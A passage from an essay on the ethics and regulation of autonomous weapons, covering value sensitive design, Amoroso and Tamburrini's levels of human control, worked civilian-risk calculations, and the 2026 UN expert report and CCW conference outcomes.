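The third is a small state that expects a larger neighbour to invade with armoured columns. It would use the munition on its own roads, where jamming would ground most of its piloted drones. Destroying 40 armoured vehicles might save a town from occupation.

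No survey has put these questions to such groups, but this is what each would have reason to say:

| Question | Deploying public | Village | Threatened small state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May an army use it on an evacuated road? | Yes | Yes, if the villagers could leave safely and can return | Yes |
| May an army use it on a road with civilian traffic? | Yes, if it endangers fewer civilians than piloted drones would | No | Yes, during an invasion, if no safer weapon would work |
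| Should a treaty ban it everywhere? | Perhaps, since the country has other weapons | Yes | Only if the neighbour would obey too |

Whose values count makes no difference when the road has been evacuated, so an army could defend using the weapon there to almost anyone. It makes a great deal of difference when families are driving on the road, and to defend that use the army would have to explain why the villagers' refusal should not decide the matter.

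Views on a treaty depend on facts as much as on values. Khaama Press counts about 100 countries in favour of adopting binding rules soon, and many of them are small. A small state that expects to face more of these munitions than it could buy should want a ban that works. But if it thinks its neighbour will cheat, it has reason to keep its own, even if it would prefer that nobody had them.

The three groups may share the same values. They could all care about civilian lives, their own soldiers and freedom from occupation, and differ only in the risk they bear and what would happen to them without the munition. If the villagers moved to the small state, they might accept the munition on their new road, even though they refused it on their old one, because it would now be protecting them.

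This suggests asking the deploying public whether it would allow the munition on its own roads, with its own children in the traffic, if it faced a comparable threat. The small state has in effect accepted that risk for its own people. Its acceptance is better evidence that the risk is worth taking than approval from people who will never face it, though a government can also be careless with its own citizens, especially a minority in a border region. If the deploying public would refuse, it needs a good reason for treating the villagers differently, and their being foreigners is not one.

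The groups would also ask for different kinds of control. The deploying public would want tests and a named officer its courts could try. The small state would want the important decisions made before launch, because jamming may prevent later ones. The villagers would want a warning of which hours to stay off the road, a way to report that a family was travelling, and someone to answer them afterwards. An army could meet all of the public's demands without doing anything the villagers asked for.

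None of the three groups represents the crews of the 40 armoured vehicles. If Heyns is right that a machine's decision to kill wrongs even an enemy fighter, the crews have grounds for complaint even when the road has been evacuated, the case in which all three groups approved of the attack. Appealing to humanity as a whole, or to a moral truth that doesn't depend on anyone's approval, would at least require considering the crews' complaint.

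## What the values imply for decisions about weapons

Before a defence ministry writes the contract for a weapon, somebody has to work out what "protect civilians" requires of that weapon in the places where the army will use it, because no tester could check the phrase itself. Diplomats who draft a treaty have the same task for many weapons at once.

### From values to requirements

Value sensitive design arranges values, norms and requirements in a value hierarchy, with values at the top and requirements at the bottom. Norms are rules about what people must do or avoid for the sake of a value. Requirements are things that engineers can build, trainers can teach or inspectors can check. One moves down the hierarchy by asking how to serve a value, and up by asking what a requirement is for.

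Turning values into norms takes judgement, because people who share a value can derive different norms from it. *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control* (Umbrello, 2021) adapts value sensitive design to autonomous weapons and separates values that a design should promote from values it must respect. Umbrello also wants the design work to continue throughout a weapon's life, because a system that keeps learning may stop embodying the values its designers intended.

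Buyers have a large part in writing the requirements. UNODA (2026), the United Nations' disarmament office, describes a briefing on this by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. During procurement, armies carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact.

Here is one way to carry three values down the hierarchy:

| Value | Norm | Requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
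| Lives | Do not use the weapon where it would probably kill more civilians than another available way of achieving the same aim | A tested error rate; limits on area and time |
| Responsibility | Before each attack, someone who understands the weapon and the situation accepts responsibility for it | Training; information about the target and the weapon's faults; records of who decided what |
| Dignity | No machine selects a person to attack | No target profiles that describe people |

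**Lives.** Suppose a contract requires that a munition mistake fewer than one in 100 civilian vehicles for armoured ones. If it mistakes none of 299 civilian vehicles in testing, the testers can be about 95% confident that it meets the requirement, because a munition with a 1% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of making no mistakes (0.99^299 ≈ 0.05). This holds only if the test vehicles resemble those the munition would encounter in use, and if nobody there is trying to fool the sensor.

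Even a reliable error rate doesn't determine how dangerous the munition is. Say that *c* civilian vehicles and *m* armoured vehicles pass it each hour, that it mistakes a share *p* of the civilian ones for armour, and that it recognises a share *q* of the armoured ones. If it explodes on the first match, the chance that it hits civilians is *cp* / (*cp* + *mq*). With invented figures of 1% for *p* and 80% for *q*, two roads give very different results:

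| Road | Civilian vehicles per hour | Armoured vehicles per hour | Chance that the strike hits civilians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Busy road with a few tanks | 100 | 2 | 38% |
| Nearly evacuated road at the front | 5 | 10 | 0.6% |

The same munition, with the same error rate, is about 60 times as likely to hit civilians on the busy road. A ministry that cares about lives therefore needs both a test result and a limit on where the army may use the munition.

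A time limit on a weapon's search reduces the risk to civilians relative to the military benefit because the commander's knowledge of the traffic goes out of date. If the traffic stayed the same, a shorter search would reduce the chances of hitting a family and of hitting a tank in the same proportion. So the required limit should depend on how quickly the place changes. Israel's Harpy NG, a loitering munition that attacks radars, can search an area for up to nine hours. In that time an enemy could drive a mobile radar from an empty field to a hospital.

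**Responsibility.** The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich says a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and withholding the order would prevent it in all of them. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that commanders can rely on such control only if they are confident that the real battlefield resembles the one they have in mind. That confidence falls in crowded places and where other machines are operating. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore argue that operators need information they can understand about the machine's processing, and an account of why it proposes a target. Operators' training should also cover the system's known and likely limits.

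A fund that automatically compensates victims would not satisfy this norm. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that compensation repairs damage, whereas criminal law condemns what somebody did, so neither can replace the other. They cite the Nuremberg Tribunal's view that crimes are committed "by men, not by abstract entities".

**Dignity.** The norm in the table implies a simple requirement, but it is unclear how widely that requirement applies. A profile that describes a tank selects an object, yet the strike kills the people inside, and nobody chose them either. Their case is arguably different from that of an infantryman targeted by his body, because a crew can stop matching the profile by leaving the tank. This difference matters only if the crew know what the munition reacts to and have time to get out.

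Dignity could also support a milder norm, that an attacker must recently have considered who is likely to die. This norm would lead to limits on area and time, much like those that protect civilians, and would not ban any type of target. People who say they care about dignity may therefore want different treaties.

### Amoroso and Tamburrini's model

Amoroso and Tamburrini give the person in control three tasks, which correspond closely to these values. The first is to act as a fail-safe. The second is to be an "accountability attractor", someone whose role would let a court fairly convict them if the attack were a crime. The third is to be a "moral agency enactor", who makes sure that a moral agent decides about the lives, bodies and property of people in the conflict, including combatants. Control is meaningful only if the person performs all three tasks.

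They reject any single standard of human control for all weapons. The Dutch government has held that control during planning can be enough. That may work for targets that planners have already mapped, but not for a weapon that attacks whatever it encounters. Banning all autonomy would outlaw missile defences that hardly anyone objects to. Having a person monitor the weapon and abort attacks suits those defences, but a fast offensive weapon could leave that person too little time to intervene.

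They therefore distinguish five levels, slightly modified from a list by Noel Sharkey:

| Level | What the person and the program do |
| --- | --- |
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them |
| L3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks while a person supervises and can abort |
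| L5 | A program selects and attacks, following goals that people set before launch |

"Bridge rules" are if-then statements that assign a level of human control to each use of a weapon, based on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in sufficiently structured surroundings, L4 is enough. Loitering, learning and swarming favour L1 or L2 because they make a weapon harder to predict.

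L1 or L2 is also the default unless states agree on an exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest L3 for mapped targets. They would also accept it for attacks on people, or on vehicles with people inside, in places such as the high seas or a desert where no civilians are present. A person would still have to check whether anyone had surrendered or was wounded. They exclude L5 unless the limits on time and space are so narrow that the choice of targets clearly traces back to a person.

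The British Brimstone missile shows how fine this last distinction can be. If a commander identifies a line of enemy tanks and fires several missiles that divide the tanks among themselves, Amoroso and Tamburrini count this as L1. If the commander marks out an area and the missiles search for valid targets inside it, they consider the link between the person and the target missing. An earlier Brimstone worked only autonomously, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person select the target with a laser.

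This model is better than a phrase like "context-appropriate" at explaining why control should vary, because each level has to serve stated purposes. One drawback is that the levels describe who does what but not how well, so an officer who takes only 20 seconds to pick a target from a program's list is still at L2. Amoroso and Tamburrini add demands on design and training, but they set no minimum time for a decision. Another drawback is that their default would let a few objecting states keep an exception off the list, even for a weapon that would save civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this as a precaution. In the present talks, by contrast, one objecting state can keep a restriction out of the text.

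### Four weapons

The value hierarchy gives clearer answers for particular weapons than for autonomous weapons in general. These are the answers it seems to give for four of them:

| Weapon | Lives | Responsibility | Dignity | Do the values agree? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ship's missile defence | Let it fire by itself, with someone able to stop it | The officer who switches on the automatic mode answers for it | No objection | Yes |
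| Mine-clearing submarine | Let it work alone once the area is clear of divers and ships | Whoever approves the area answers for it | No objection | Yes |
| Loitering munition against radars or vehicles | Allow it where few civilians are present and the information is recent | The commander must know the area and the weapon's faults | Disputed, because crews die without anyone choosing them | Partly |
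| Drone that attacks people by profile | Forbid it unless it proves safer for civilians than the alternatives | Achievable, with narrow limits and good records | Forbid it, or at least limit it severely | For now |

Autonomy is easiest to defend in the ship's missile defence. The target is a missile, a human would often be too slow, and the people the system protects are on board. The danger is that the system might hit something else, such as an airliner, so the main requirements are a test of whether it can tell missiles from other objects and a rule about when the crew may switch it to automatic. If the navy adds small boats to the target profile, the same gun becomes a weapon that kills people, and the crew of each boat could raise the same complaint as the crew of a tank.

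For the mine-clearing submarine, Amoroso and Tamburrini's model may be stricter than the values behind it require. Radio barely works under water, so nobody can easily supervise the submarine or approve each detonation. Unless states agree on an exception, the model's default would forbid the submarine from working alone. But if the navy has cleared the area of divers and ships, the rule seems to protect no one, so states should have little trouble agreeing on an exception.

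The loitering munition raises different problems with different targets. Few civilian objects give off a signal like a radar's, so a munition aimed at radars may rarely strike anything else by mistake. But the munition's target profile doesn't cover what is near the radar, and the blast may kill people in the hospital across the street. With vehicles, the difficulty is recognizing the target, as the example of the two roads shows.

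Requiring a person to approve each strike would reduce both dangers, but the enemy can jam the communications link this requires. If that happens, a small state facing an armoured invasion has to choose between protecting the people on the road and protecting those in the town the tanks are approaching. Ranking lives above the other values would not help, because everyone involved may already be thinking only of lives.

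Concern for lives and concern for dignity both count against the drone that attacks people, as long as nobody has shown that it can reliably recognise civilians, the wounded and people trying to surrender. If someone did show this, the two concerns could support different decisions about the drone.

### Deciding a conflict

Engineers can resolve some conflicts between these values by changing the design. A drone could search by itself, stop itself when it detects a child, and need a person's approval before it attacks anyone. But getting approval requires a working communications link and enough time, so this design will not settle every case.

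One way to settle the rest is to rank the values, which always gives an answer but may give a terrible one. Putting dignity first, as Heyns did in 2013, could mean accepting any number of civilian deaths. If lives always come first, a tiny and uncertain gain in accuracy would justify leaving no one who could be held responsible for an attack.

Weighing the values avoids these extremes, but it requires someone to say how many lives a human decision is worth. Few people can give a number, though most could say that one life lost in a million attacks is too few to matter and that a thousand lost in one attack is too many to ignore.

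Umbrello's distinction between values to promote and values to respect suggests a compromise. An army might treat some demands as limits, such as never attacking civilians deliberately and always having someone who can answer for a strike. Within those limits, it would look for the weapon that kills the fewest people. This approach works well for lives and responsibility but doesn't help much with dignity, because people disagree about whether dignity sets a limit.

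What the values imply also depends on whether the decision is about a single attack or a general rule. Suppose a treaty bans drones that select people, but exempts any drone that its owner has tested and found safer than soldiers. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that each correct finding saves 10 civilians and each mistaken one leads to 20 more civilian deaths. The exemption then saves lives overall only if more than two-thirds of the findings are correct. An army that tests its own drones in secret, and wants to use them, may not be that reliable. So someone who cares only about saving lives could reject the exemption while accepting that some of the drones would be safer than soldiers.

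Outside inspectors and public results could raise *t*, so a person who cares only about lives should want the treaty to include a date for reviewing the ban and be willing to lift it. A person who thinks machine selection wrongs the soldier would keep the ban even if every finding were correct. Both can sign the same treaty today, but they should expect to disagree about the review clause.

### The Red Cross proposal and existing law

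Anews reports that after the treaty conference in November 2026, the ICRC again asked for rules that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target humans, and restrict the rest. The ban on targeting people and the ICRC's proposal to limit targets to objects that are military by nature serve dignity and the protection of civilians. The ban on unpredictable weapons also serves responsibility, because commanders cannot foresee the harm such a weapon will cause or fairly be held responsible for it.

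Relying on existing law means adding no new prohibitions and leaving each state to check that its weapons can obey the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Applied to the four weapons, the approaches seem to differ like this:

| Weapon | Amoroso and Tamburrini | ICRC proposal | Existing law alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ship's missile defence | L4, if states agree | Allowed within limits | Allowed if each attack is lawful |
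| Mine-clearing submarine | L1 or L2, unless states agree on an exception | Allowed within limits | Allowed if each attack is lawful |
| Loitering munition | L1 or L2 | Allowed within limits against military radars and tanks, but not ordinary trucks | Allowed if each attack is lawful |
| Drone that attacks people | L1 or L2, or L3 where no civilians are present | Banned | Allowed if it can distinguish lawful targets |

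The proposals differ most on weapons that nobody has thought of yet. The ICRC's proposal would let an army use a new weapon with some autonomy if neither prohibition covers it and it stays within the restrictions. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require the highest levels of control until states agreed on something else.

Supporters of existing law also care about lives and responsibility. *Human Responsibility Retained*, published by the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the American military academy at West Point, explains that the United States helped to draft 11 guiding principles in 2019. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies in full and nobody can delegate responsibility for obeying it to a machine. Russia also appeals to the value of lives when it claims that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful. There is a fair argument for relying on existing law, because a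 general duty can outlast a technology, while a detailed ban may one day forbid a weapon safer than those it still allows.

Existing law gives dignity little weight, because it generally permits killing enemy combatants regardless of who or what selected them. It also leaves each state to review its own weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that the criteria for these reviews may differ between states, and that a weapon that fails a state's review today could pass later if the state changes its policy.

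States are not all bound by the same existing law. Türkiye is not a party to the 1977 protocol that sets out many of the rules on attacks. In September its delegate said that Türkiye would review weapons under its own obligations, and that accepting the experts' text did not mean accepting it as customary law that binds everyone (United Nations transcript, 4 September 2026). The legal protection a soldier or villager has may therefore depend on which state is using the weapon.

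### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts officially adopted its final report by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The delegates "stopped the clock" that evening and finished in the early hours of Saturday. Presenting the report the following week, the chair divided its contents into five parts, according to a United Nations transcript:

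- a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems;
- a statement that international humanitarian law applies to them, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, including how people exercise them;
- measures to reduce risks during a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and expected effects;
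- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The description depends on what a system can do, so it seems to cover all four weapons in the tables, as long as they count as lethal. A ship's gun with an automatic mode would not be excluded merely because its main purpose is defence.

Most of the report consists of norms, including norms for responsibility and for obeying the law, which protects lives. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation had argued that the text needed to include human control to determine who would be legally responsible for a war crime. The chair's list has no separate norm for dignity.

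The final text also lost wording that could have led to requirements, such as the references to reliability. It does not specify what error rate a ministry should demand or how long a munition may search. According to a United Nations transcript, Armenia had hoped the text would keep the draft's safeguards on reliability and bias, and also address the transfer of these weapons and the risk that they end up in the wrong hands.

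Switzerland assessed the draft by whether it kept a "two-tier" structure, in which states prohibit some systems and regulate others, and its delegate thought on a first reading that it did. The ICRC's proposal has the same structure but differs from the draft in what it prohibits. Human Rights Watch describes the report's restrictions as applying to systems that cannot comply with the law, so they would apparently not cover a drone that lawfully selected enemy soldiers.

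The text is not binding, as Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* notes. An article from the Lieber Institute concludes that the report does little more than repeat existing law. That seems a little harsh, since 128 states with very different interests now share a description of the weapons they are discussing. But the article's conclusion is close to Türkiye's reading, and a state that wants no new duties can accept the report without changing its plans.

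The experts recommended that the CCW's Review Conference in November endorse their set of rules without deciding what kind of instrument the rules might belong to. They also recommended that the conference decide by consensus how the group would continue.

### The October vote and the November conference

Before that conference met, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, took up the question. In October, 163 states there supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The committee decides by majority, so the states that voted against the resolution could not block it, but the resolution could not oblige the CCW to act.

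The Review Conference ran in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. It gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to continue developing an instrument, but did not agree to negotiate a treaty. According to Anews, the experts must advise states in 2028 on the instrument's legal status, and one option is to add it to the convention as a binding protocol. Procedural disputes also prevented states from formally reviewing the convention and its existing protocols.

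UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a significant achievement anyway and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that expressed support for a treaty during the conference. It also complained that campaigners and observers were excluded from many of the discussions, which limited what they could say about humanitarian concerns.

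The subject of the new mandate matters as well as the legal form. Anews describes the future instrument as being about applying and implementing international humanitarian law. Requirements that protect civilians, including tested error rates and limits on area and time, fit that subject easily. So do training and records, because they help people obey the law and help courts establish who broke it. A ban on machines that select enemy soldiers fits less well, since its supporters want it even where an attack would be lawful. They could argue that the Martens clause makes the ban part of the law, but one state that disagreed could keep it out of the instrument.

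States could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did when they banned anti-personnel mines. Stop Killer Robots had named the General Assembly as a possible forum if states could not agree in the CCW. If no state had a veto, those that want a ban on targeting people could probably write one, but the states that make the most advanced weapons might not join. For someone who mainly wants to save lives, the choice depends on whether a weak rule that binds those states would prevent more deaths than a strong rule that binds only other states. Someone who thinks killing by machine is wrong in itself has a further reason to prefer the strong rule, because a ban can help establish that such killing is unacceptable, even among states that have not signed it.
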